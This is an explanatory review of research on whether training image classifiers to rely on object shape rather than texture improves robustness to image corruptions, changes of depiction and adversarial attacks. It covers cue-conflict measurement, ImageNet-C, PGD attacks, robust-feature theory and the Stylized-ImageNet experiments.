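# Whether stronger shape bias makes image classifiers more robust to distribution shift and adversarial attack

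## What shape bias and robustness mean and how they are measured

Shape bias is how often an image classifier follows an object's shape rather than its surface texture when the two point to different answers. Robustness is how well a classifier keeps answering correctly when its images change, whether through fog or camera noise, a switch from photographs to drawings, or deliberate alterations meant to cause mistakes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that standard classifiers rely heavily on texture, and that a classifier trained to rely on shape also handled many kinds of image distortion better. Many readers concluded that relying on shape caused the improvement.

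If those readers were right, training a classifier to rely on shape would by itself make it robust to disturbances nobody had planned for. If shape bias and robustness merely tend to occur in the same models, raising shape bias could fail to improve robustness and might reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures.

An image classifier is a program that takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list; the label with the highest score is its answer. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the answers fit the labels on a large set of example images. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), filters a few pixels wide slide across the picture to detect local patterns. Each layer of filters works on the output of the previous layer, so later layers respond to larger regions. AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 are CNNs, and most experiments in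 this field use ResNet-50. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and combines information from all the patches at each layer, so it can relate distant parts of the image from the start.

Most of these models learn from ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. In-distribution accuracy is a model's accuracy on new images of the same kind as its training images, measured here on a separate set of ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50's first guess is correct for about 76% of these test photographs.

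### Measuring shape bias

An ordinary photograph of a cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the classifier used. Geirhos and colleagues therefore built cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture indicate different categories. They defined texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, and shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including the inner ones as well as the silhouette. They started from 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle, clock and truck, and from 48 photographs of textures, three per category. For animals, the textures were close-ups of skin or fur. For bottles, they used photographs of many bottles side by side, reasoning that a crowd of similar objects can be treated as a texture.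 They kept only pictures that all four of the networks named above classified correctly, so that a strange answer to a hybrid could not result from a network failing to recognise one of the original pictures.

They then combined the pictures by style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface appearance of another. They made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. The analysis uses 1,200 of these, leaving out the 80 whose shape and texture come from the same category. One of the images is a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence, and its next two predictions were indri (a lemur) and black swan. It classified the plain photograph of the same cat as a tabby cat with 71.1% confidence.

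Ten people took the same test. They saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise, and had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers sorted the 1,000 ImageNet labels into the same 16 categories.

The score is a simple ratio:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

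Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of images for which the classifier's answer matched the shape's category, and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number for which it matched the texture's category. The calculation excludes answers that match neither. Suppose a classifier's answers match the shape on 162 of the 1,200 images, the texture on 578 and neither on 460. Its shape bias is 162/740, or 21.9%. A score below 50% counts as texture bias.

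The human participants scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told another group of people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, but these participants still often answered with the shape. Geirhos and colleagues also noted that many of the hybrids were hard for both people and networks to recognise, and the ratio does not count failures to recognise them.

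Networks' shape-bias scores vary between studies. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the same test and got 28.2% for an AlexNet with the usual training, about fifteen points below the earlier value, though their ResNet-50 came close to the original. Papers also average the scores differently. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, gives the median of the per-category scores. Critics also dispute how cleanly the images separate shape from texture, because the transferred textures bring pieces of outline with them, as *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out.

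One weakness of the shape bias ratio, whatever images are used, is that it can rise without the model getting any better at recognizing shapes, because it also rises when the model chooses the texture label less often. Hermann and colleagues reported shape and texture choices separately, as the share of all images on which the model gave the shape's label (shape match) and the share on which it gave the texture's label (texture match). Some of their models learned from ImageNet labels. Others first learned a task that needs no labels, either judging how far a picture had been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees) or, in the "exemplar" method, giving altered copies of one picture similar internal descriptions. The researchers then froze the convolutional layers and retrained only the last part of each network on ImageNet's labels.

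| Network and training | Shape match | Texture match | Neither | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 21.9% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-50, rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| AlexNet, labels | 17.5% | 41.2% | 41.3% | 29.8% | 57.0% |
| AlexNet, exemplar | 12.6% | 29.5% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 37.2% |

The rotation-trained ResNet-50 has a shape bias ten points higher than its ordinary counterpart, but its shape match is less than one point higher. If texture match had stayed at 48.2%, that gain would have raised shape bias only from 21.9% to 22.8%. Nearly all of the rise comes from the network recognising fewer textures. The two AlexNets have shape biases within a tenth of a point of each other, yet the exemplar-trained one is clearly worse at naming shapes. A reported rise in shape bias therefore means little without the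 shape match and texture match behind it.

### Robustness to corruption, to depiction and to attack

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is given later, such as pencil sketches or photographs degraded by bad weather. A model can classify the weather-degraded photographs well and the sketches badly. An adversarial attack differs from both because the attacker tailors the change to the model. Researchers use separate tests for weather, sketches and attacks.

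For spoiled photographs the standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took ImageNet's test photographs and applied 15 kinds of computer-generated damage, from the families of noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, each at five levels of severity. Models are not supposed to train on these corruptions, though the rules permit other distortions. Since fog does more harm than a change of brightness, the authors scale each error rate against AlexNet's. For a corruption type $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the model's error rate at severity $s$,

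$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7, with values that run from 57 for brightness to 89 for blur of the kind that frosted glass produces.

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that, averaged over the corruption types, it makes about 77% as many mistakes as AlexNet, not that it gets 76.7% of the images wrong. On clean photographs it makes 55% as many (an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%), so part of its lower mCE comes from better clean accuracy that carries over to corrupted images. To remove that part, Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. By that measure, they found negligible change between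 AlexNet and the ResNets. When a training method lowers mCE, it makes sense to check whether clean accuracy changed too.

Testing classifiers on other kinds of depiction requires new images, since no filter turns a photograph of a lighthouse into a cartoon of one. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,000 images, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers searched Google Images for "sketch of" each class name, limited the results to black and white, and removed wrong ones by hand. Where a class had too few images, they added flipped and rotated copies. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which covers more styles but only 200 of the ImageNet classes. Its 30,000 images include paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries,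 tattoos and sculptures. The choice of classes depended partly on what was available, since artists depict strawberries more often than radiators.

ImageNet's instructions asked annotators for "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", so the dataset was meant to exclude pictures like those in ImageNet-R. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 has an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary photographs of ImageNet-R's 200 classes and 63.9% on ImageNet-R itself. A link with shape bias seems more natural on this test than on any other, since a line drawing keeps an object's outline but removes its surface texture.

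An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, to make a model misclassify it. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, and is measured with a norm, a rule for computing the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With $\varepsilon = 4/255$, a common choice, each value can change by at most 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which people barely notice. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the change in one small patch or spread it across the image. Budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image by 4/255 gives a change of size 0.016 in $\ell_\infty$ and about 6.1 in $\ell_2$.

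To find a harmful change, attackers use the model's own loss, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attack. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, it looks among the permitted changes $S$ for the $\delta$ that makes the loss $L$ largest. The outer part is adversarial training, which adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to keep even that worst loss small. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to carry out the inner search:

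$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

At each step, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss (the sign of the gradient) and moves the value by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. If the resulting image is outside the budget, the projection $\Pi$ replaces it with the nearest permitted image. The attacker then repeats the step. The model's accuracy on the final images is its adversarial accuracy for that budget and norm.

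PGD can miss adversarial examples, so the accuracy it measures is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes that bound too high. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated worse points could still exist.

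Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's average performance on corruptions chosen without regard to the model, and adversarial robustness as its worst-case performance within the perturbation budget. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 versions of ResNet-50 and found that accuracy under PGD did not correlate with accuracy on most other tests, although accuracies on those other tests mostly correlated with one another. Evidence that shape bias improves accuracy on foggy images therefore does not show that it improves accuracy under adversarial attack.

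### Correlation across models

Much of the evidence on shape bias comes from comparing many finished models. A researcher measures the shape bias of each, measures its accuracy on some robustness test, and checks whether models that rank high on the one also rank high on the other. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this. With $n$ models and no ties, and with $d_i$ the difference between model $i$'s two ranks,

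$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation $r$ is 1 when the two orderings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For example, if five models have shape-bias ranks 1 to 5 and robustness ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4, and $r = 1 - (6 \cdot 4)/(5 \cdot 24) = 0.8$. To check whether such a value could be due to chance, Gavrikov and Keuper shuffle one of the lists many times and count how often the correlation is at least as strong.

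Rank correlation detects only trends that keep the same direction. If robustness rises with shape bias up to a point and then falls, so that five models ordered by increasing shape bias have robustness ranks 1, 4, 5, 3, 2, the coefficient is only 0.1 even though the two are related. Gavrikov and Keuper had to look at scatterplots to find this pattern among adversarially trained models.

Even a strong correlation between shape bias and robustness doesn't show that one causes the other, because a third factor can raise both. For example, Hermann and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7% by adding Gaussian noise to half of its training images. A network trained this way would probably do well on the Gaussian-noise part of ImageNet-C whatever cues it uses to recognise objects. Comparing it with an ordinary ResNet-50 could therefore suggest that shape bias brings resistance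 to noise, even though training on noise would explain the result by itself.

Differences in overall model quality can mislead in the same way. Among 16 high-performing models of various designs, Hermann and colleagues found that shape bias rose with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, which also tends to go with accuracy on corrupted images and drawings. Shape bias and robustness could therefore rise together across a mix of weak and strong models with no direct link between them. Differences in training data can mislead too. A model trained on a billion Instagram pictures has seen many cartoons, which helps it on ImageNet-R for reasons that need not involve shape bias.

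Gavrikov and Keuper addressed some of this by comparing only ResNet-50s, none of them trained on outside data, and many correlations from earlier studies vanished. Their models still differ in training method, and they say their collection can neither prove nor rule out a causal link. Testing for one requires an experiment that changes a network's shape bias and nothing else. This is hard to do because the methods that raise shape bias alter the training images, the training objective or the architecture, and any of these changes can affect robustness independently of shape bias.

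## Why relying on shape might help, and when it would not

Geirhos and colleagues explained their robustness result by arguing that noise, rain and snow easily distort the fine pattern of a surface, while "the object shape remains relatively stable". A classifier that recognises a bear by its outline should therefore lose less accuracy in a snowstorm than one that recognises it by its fur. They suggested that this also explains why people cope so well with distorted pictures. Researchers still rely on this argument. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites "many studies" for the finding that shape-biased models are more robust. Girija (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, attributes the poor performance of standard networks to texture bias and penalises the use of texture during training.

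The argument depends on three unstated premises. The first is that the change in the images damages texture more than shape. That seems likely for snow, but blur softens contours, and *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) lists edges among the features that blur diminishes. Geirhos and colleagues found that a network they trained on stylised images did worse than an ordinary one on blurred images, and they thought its reliance on sharp edges might be the reason.

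The second premise is that the classifier can still recognise objects by their shape. When Geirhos and colleagues showed four standard networks black silhouettes and edge drawings, the networks recognised far fewer of them than people did, and the gap was wider for the edge drawings. The researchers cautioned that the networks had never seen such pictures, which could explain some of the gap. Similar evidence comes from segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image with the object it belongs to. According to *Convolutional Neural Networks Rarely Learn Shape for Semantic Segmentation* (2023), networks learned shape only when no other feature identified the object and their filters responded to regions large enough for the object's size.

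The third premise is that training changed which cue the network relies on and nothing else that matters for robustness. Repainting photographs in the styles of random paintings removes their original texture, but it also exposes the network to many different colours and surface patterns. In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) pointed out that this is a form of data augmentation. The variety might produce the robustness, with the higher shape bias as a by-product.

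### A model with two cues

A small model makes it possible to see what each premise contributes. Let an image belong to class $y = +1$ or $y = -1$, each equally likely. The classifier receives two numbers, a shape cue $s$ drawn from $\mathcal{N}(y, 1)$ and a texture cue $t$ drawn from $\mathcal{N}(2y, 1)$. Both have random noise of the same size, but texture separates the classes twice as well. The classifier adds the cues with weights $w = (w_s, w_t)$ and answers with the sign of the sum. That sum is normally distributed with mean $y\,(w \cdot \mu)$ and standard deviation $|w|$, where $\mu = (1, 2)$, so

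$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu}{|w|}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The best weights are proportional to $\mu$. With $w = (1, 2)$, the fraction is $5/\sqrt{5} = 2.24$ and accuracy is 98.7%. A classifier that uses shape alone, $w = (1, 0)$, has an accuracy of $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%.

The model also has a cue-conflict test, in which shape indicates one class and texture the other, so the means are 1 and −2. For three sets of weights, the table gives the shape bias on this test and the accuracy under four conditions. A shift that erases a cue sets its mean to zero and leaves only the noise. The attacker can push the texture cue by 2 and the shape cue by 0.2 towards the wrong answer.

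| Weights (shape, texture) | Shape bias | Unchanged images | Texture erased | Shape erased | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 9.0% | 98.7% | 67.3% | 96.3% | 64.0% |
| (1, 1) | 24.0% | 98.3% | 76.0% | 92.1% | 71.4% |
| (1, 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 50.0% | 78.8% |

These numbers are illustrative, since the strengths of 1 and 2 and the attacker's limits are assumed rather than measured from photographs. In the model, the benefit of relying on shape depends on which cue the shift or the attacker damages. The shape-only classifier beats the best ordinary one by 17 points when texture disappears and trails it by 46 points when shape disappears.

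Real corruptions rarely erase a cue completely, so partial damage matters too. Suppose a shift lowers the mean of the texture cue from 2 to $m$ and leaves shape untouched. The classifier with weights (1, 2) then gets $\Phi((1 + 2m)/\sqrt{5})$, which equals the shape-only classifier's 84.1% when $m$ is about 0.62. Texture has to lose 69% of its strength before relying on shape alone is better. The first premise therefore needs to be stronger than Geirhos and colleagues' wording suggests: snow has to make texture a worse cue than shape, not just damage texture more than outline.

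The middle row is more encouraging for shape bias. Moving from weights of (1, 2) to (1, 1) loses 0.4 points on unchanged images but gains almost 9 when texture disappears. A moderate increase in shape bias could therefore be worthwhile if the likely shifts damage texture. The size of that loss depends on how informative each cue is, which also varies in practice. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) found in *Shape-Biased CNNs Are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness* that shape is not always the better cue.

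The third premise can also fail in this model. Suppose training on varied images leaves the weights at (1, 2) but teaches the network to recognize texture in damaged images, so that a shift that would have erased the texture cue leaves half of it ($m = 1$). Accuracy under that shift rises from 67.3% to 91.0%, well above the shape-only classifier, while shape bias on undamaged conflict images stays at 9.0%. A robustness gain after training on altered images therefore does not prove that the network changed which cues it relies on.

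### Robust and non-robust features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a similar model to study adversarial attacks in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each example has one sturdy feature and $d$ weak ones. The sturdy feature $x_1$ equals the label $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from $\mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$ with a tiny $\eta$. If $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, one weak feature alone gives the right answer about 51% of the time, but the average of all of them has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ can move the mean of the average to $-0.03y$, which makes a classifier that relies on the average almost always wrong. The same shift hardly affects $x_1$, which has size 1.

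Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this setting any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

under the attack. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary examples can't exceed 19% on attacked ones. The factor of 19 has a simple origin. In 5% of ordinary examples the sturdy feature is wrong and the weak ones are right, so a very accurate classifier has to follow the weak ones whenever the two disagree. The attacker then creates the same disagreement in the other 95%, where the sturdy feature is right, and the classifier follows the weak features to the wrong answer. Each ordinary mistake it accepts by trusting the sturdy feature can save up to 19 answers under attack.

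An attacked example in this model works like a cue-conflict image. The sturdy feature could stand for shape and the weak features for texture, although Tsipras and colleagues don't make that comparison. They prove that ordinary training of a linear classifier leads to over 99% accuracy on clean examples and under 1% on attacked ones, while adversarial training leads to accuracy $p$ on both. In their setting, a classifier resists the attack only if its training penalises reliance on the weak features.

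Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned these ideas into general definitions. A feature is any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to mean zero and variance one. It is $\rho$-useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \geq \rho$, meaning that it correlates with the label. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it stays correlated under the worst permitted change:

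$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. In the two-cue model, texture has a usefulness of 0.89 and shape 0.71 after rescaling. The attacker reduces texture's usefulness to 0 but shape's only to 0.57. The definition depends on the set of permitted changes $\Delta$, so a feature can be robust to pixel changes of up to 4/255 and useless in fog.

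Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two classes that form Gaussian clouds with means $\pm\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. The two-cue model is the special case in which the cues are independent and have equal variance. They traced vulnerability to a mismatch between the directions in which the data vary and the distance measure that limits the attacker. The two-cue model has this mismatch because the attacker can move texture ten times as far as shape. In their analysis, adversarial training lowers the weight on fragile directions by making the classifier treat them as noisier than they are.

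Their experiments show that networks use such features. They took CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and chose a random class for each training image. They altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it that class, then labelled it with that class. Most of the labels look wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, against 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing, so the small alterations carried information about the classes. The researchers also built training images that mostly kept the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with good accuracy on attacked images as well as ordinary ones.

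Later work questions how far this explanation extends. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that exploit blind spots in one network's weights without using any non-robust feature, a possibility that Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether non-robust features are useful enough to learn good representations from. The most awkward finding for shape bias comes from *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), which describes non-robust features that respond to small, meaningless-looking patterns entangled with the patterns behind robust features. If many features are like this, a network may be unable to give up its fragile cues without also getting worse at recognising shape, a difficulty that a model with two separate cues leaves out. A network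 could also recognise outlines through fragile pixel patterns, and so score high on cue-conflict images but still fail under attack.

### Which frequencies a corruption damages

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation of robustness to non-adversarial corruptions based on spatial frequency rather than shape. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones (low frequency) to fine ones (high frequency), and photographs have most of their energy in the broad ones. The researchers subtracted each clean image from its corrupted copy to find which frequencies a corruption affects. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so it has a larger share of its energy in the high ones than a photograph does. Many blurs remove or change high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly alter low ones.

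They then trained versions of ResNet-50 with a filter in front. A low-pass filter removes fine detail, and the high-pass filter in this test removed only the broadest patterns. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs, averaged over the five severities for the corrupted ones, was:

| Images | No filter | Low-pass | High-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
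| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

The low-pass network gained 18 points on frosted-glass blur and lost 17 on fog, and the high-pass network showed the reverse pattern. Training on Gaussian noise helped with noise and hurt with fog, as did adversarial training in the smaller CIFAR-10 experiments. The two-cue lesson therefore also applies to frequency bands, since relying more on one band helps with some corruptions and hurts with others.

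The account works less well for low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog, and its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggested that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns, because broad patterns hold so much of a photograph's content. Adversarial attacks are not limited to fine detail either. PGD changes made against an ordinary network contained more high-frequency energy than photographs do, but those made against an adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency. An attacker can therefore still use low-frequency changes against a network that discards fine detail.

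This account is distinct from the stability argument because texture isn't always high-frequency and shape isn't always low-frequency. Girija's paper describes texture as "local, high-frequency patterns", but a zebra's stripes seen close up are broad, low-frequency bands, and a crisp outline requires high frequencies because it is an abrupt change in brightness. A network can become more shape-biased by attending to sharp edges or to coarse blobs. If the frequency account is right, blur should hurt a network that relies on sharp edges, and fog should hurt one that relies on coarse blobs. Gavrikov and Keuper were surprised to find a correlation between a bias towards high frequencies and generalisation.

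Large-scale structure may not be especially stable inside a network either. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each internal feature of a ResNet-18 moves when noise or fog changes the input, relative to how far the input itself moved. Many features were stable in the early layers, but far fewer were in the deeper layers, which respond to larger regions. The paper suggests that features become more sensitive to such corruptions as they take in more global structure. This is weak evidence against the stability argument, because the measure doesn't separate shape from texture and small disturbances can grow from layer to layer whatever the features represent. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a cue is robust because it covers a large part of the image.

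### What to expect from the experiments

If the stability argument is right, any training method that makes a network better at recognising shape should improve its accuracy on most corruptions, even a method without varied styles, such as training on edge maps. Accuracy on sketches should improve most, because they come closest to the "texture erased" condition, provided the network can recognise objects in line drawings. The strongest objection is that the robustness may come from variety in the training images instead. In that case, robustness should improve even when the altered images keep much of their natural texture, and a high shape bias obtained without variety should help little. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) gives reason to doubt a general benefit. It reports that as shape bias rose, accuracy usually improved on changes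 of style but fell on noise, even though outlines should survive noise.

The theory of robust features implies that a shape-biased network trained in the ordinary way should still fail under adversarial attack, because ordinary training encourages the network to use any predictive feature, however fragile. Adversarial training should help, with some loss of clean accuracy, but it should raise shape bias only if the features that remain predictive under the allowed perturbations happen to be contours.

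Under the frequency account, networks should gain on some types of corruption and lose on others, so mean corruption error could hide a large loss on fog behind a gain on noise. Fog also helps distinguish this account from that of Gilmer and colleagues (2019), who argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors on noisy images and adversarial examples are two forms of the same phenomenon, and that better adversarial robustness should go along with better performance under realistic corruptions. Both accounts suggest that adversarially trained networks should do well in noise, but only the frequency account suggests that they should do worse in fog. Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did do worse in fog, with 72.6% accuracy against 90.0% for the ordinary network.

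## The 2019 experiment with stylised training images

The stability argument applies to networks that recognise objects mainly by shape, but none of the standard CNNs that Geirhos and colleagues tested did so. They suspected the training images were the reason. Earlier work had shown that networks limited to small image patches can classify ImageNet photographs well, so a network may not need to learn how the parts of an object fit together. To test their suspicion, they altered the training images so that texture no longer predicted the class, then trained an unchanged ResNet-50 architecture on them.

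### Making Stylized-ImageNet

Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) is a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the colours and surface patterns of a randomly chosen painting. The styles come from Painter by Numbers, a collection of 79,434 paintings on the data-science site Kaggle. Geirhos and colleagues cropped each painting to a square, shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels, and stylised every ImageNet photograph once. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs, so each painting supplies the style for roughly 16, usually from unrelated classes. Texture is therefore almost useless for predicting the label.

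The repainting method is adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which Huang and Belongie (2017) introduced in *Arbitrary Style Transfer*. A trained network first converts both pictures into feature maps, grids that record how strongly each filter responds at each position. The average and spread of a filter's responses carry much of a picture's style, and the positions of the strong responses carry its layout. For a feature map $x$ from the photograph and the matching map $y$ from the painting, AdaIN computes

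$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Suppose a filter has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on the photograph, and mean 5 and standard deviation 3 on the painting. A response of 4, two standard deviations above the photograph's mean, becomes 11, two standard deviations above the painting's. The strongest responses stay where they were. A second network, the decoder, then turns the adjusted maps back into a picture.

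Geirhos and colleagues had made their cue-conflict test images with a slower style-transfer method. They chose AdaIN for training partly because the slower method would have taken far too long on all of ImageNet. They also wanted training and test images to come from different methods, so that a network couldn't raise its shape bias by learning the quirks of one of them.

The experiment used BagNets to check that stylising removes texture cues. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 limited to image patches 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, so they can't relate distant parts of an image. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of test images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring answers.

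| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on SIN | Trained and tested on SIN | Trained on SIN, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

With 9-pixel patches, a BagNet reaches 70.0% on ImageNet and only 10.0% on SIN, while the full ResNet-50 falls much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that SIN forces a network to combine information from across the image. That seems right for the smallest patches, but the 33-pixel BagNet still classifies almost half of the stylised images correctly, so patches of that size keep a good deal of useful information. The test also doesn't show that the lost information was all texture, because style transfer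 can distort the short contours inside a patch as well. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues describe global shapes as "(more or less) intact" in their code repository, *Stylized ImageNet*.

The ResNet-50 trained on SIN also did better on ordinary photographs (82.6%) than on stylised ones (79.0%), which Geirhos and colleagues took as a sign that shape-based features generalise well. This evidence is weakened by the fact, given in the appendix, that they started every network from weights already trained on ImageNet because this gave better results than starting from scratch. The SIN network had therefore learned from the original photographs before training on stylised ones.

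### Four versions of ResNet-50

The main comparison is between four ResNet-50 networks. The first is the standard network, trained only on ImageNet. The second was trained on SIN for 60 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). The third was trained for 45 epochs on SIN and ImageNet combined, which doubled the size of the training set. Geirhos and colleagues made the fourth, which they called Shape-ResNet, by training the third network for another 60 epochs on ImageNet alone, a step known as fine-tuning.

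Training on SIN alone raised shape bias from 22% to 81%, close to the human level in many categories, and AlexNet and VGG-16 shifted in the same direction. Geirhos and colleagues also tested images made without style transfer, by filling one object's silhouette with another's texture. The SIN network again chose the shape more often than the standard network did, though the researchers warned that these images separate shape from texture less cleanly. Stylised training seems to change what the network relies on.

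They first tested robustness with a set of laboratory distortions: uniform noise, phase noise, lower contrast, high-pass and low-pass filtering, and three "eidolon" manipulations, which scramble an image's local structure. The SIN network was a few points less accurate than the standard one on undistorted images but more accurate on almost all the distortions, often matching people, without having trained on any of them. The exception was low-pass filtering, which blurs images, a weakness described in the previous section. The researchers thought the paintings might have given SIN too much fine detail.

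They then tested the networks on ImageNet-C. Joint training on SIN and ImageNet cut mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3 and helped with 13 of the 15 corruptions, all except zoom blur and brightness. The body of the paper reports this result, and the appendix gives the errors of all four networks on every corruption. The table below shows eight corruptions and the mean of all 15; lower is better.

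| Corruption | ImageNet only | SIN only | SIN and ImageNet | Both, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 79.8 | 71.2 | 66.2 | 75.9 |
| Snow | 77.8 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| Fog | 66.1 | 66.0 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| Contrast | 71.4 | 63.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| Defocus blur | 74.7 | 88.8 | 69.6 | 71.7 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 79.7 |
| Brightness | 56.6 | 79.0 | 57.8 | 55.7 |
| JPEG compression | 76.8 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 73.2 |
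| Mean of all 15 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 69.3 | 73.8 |

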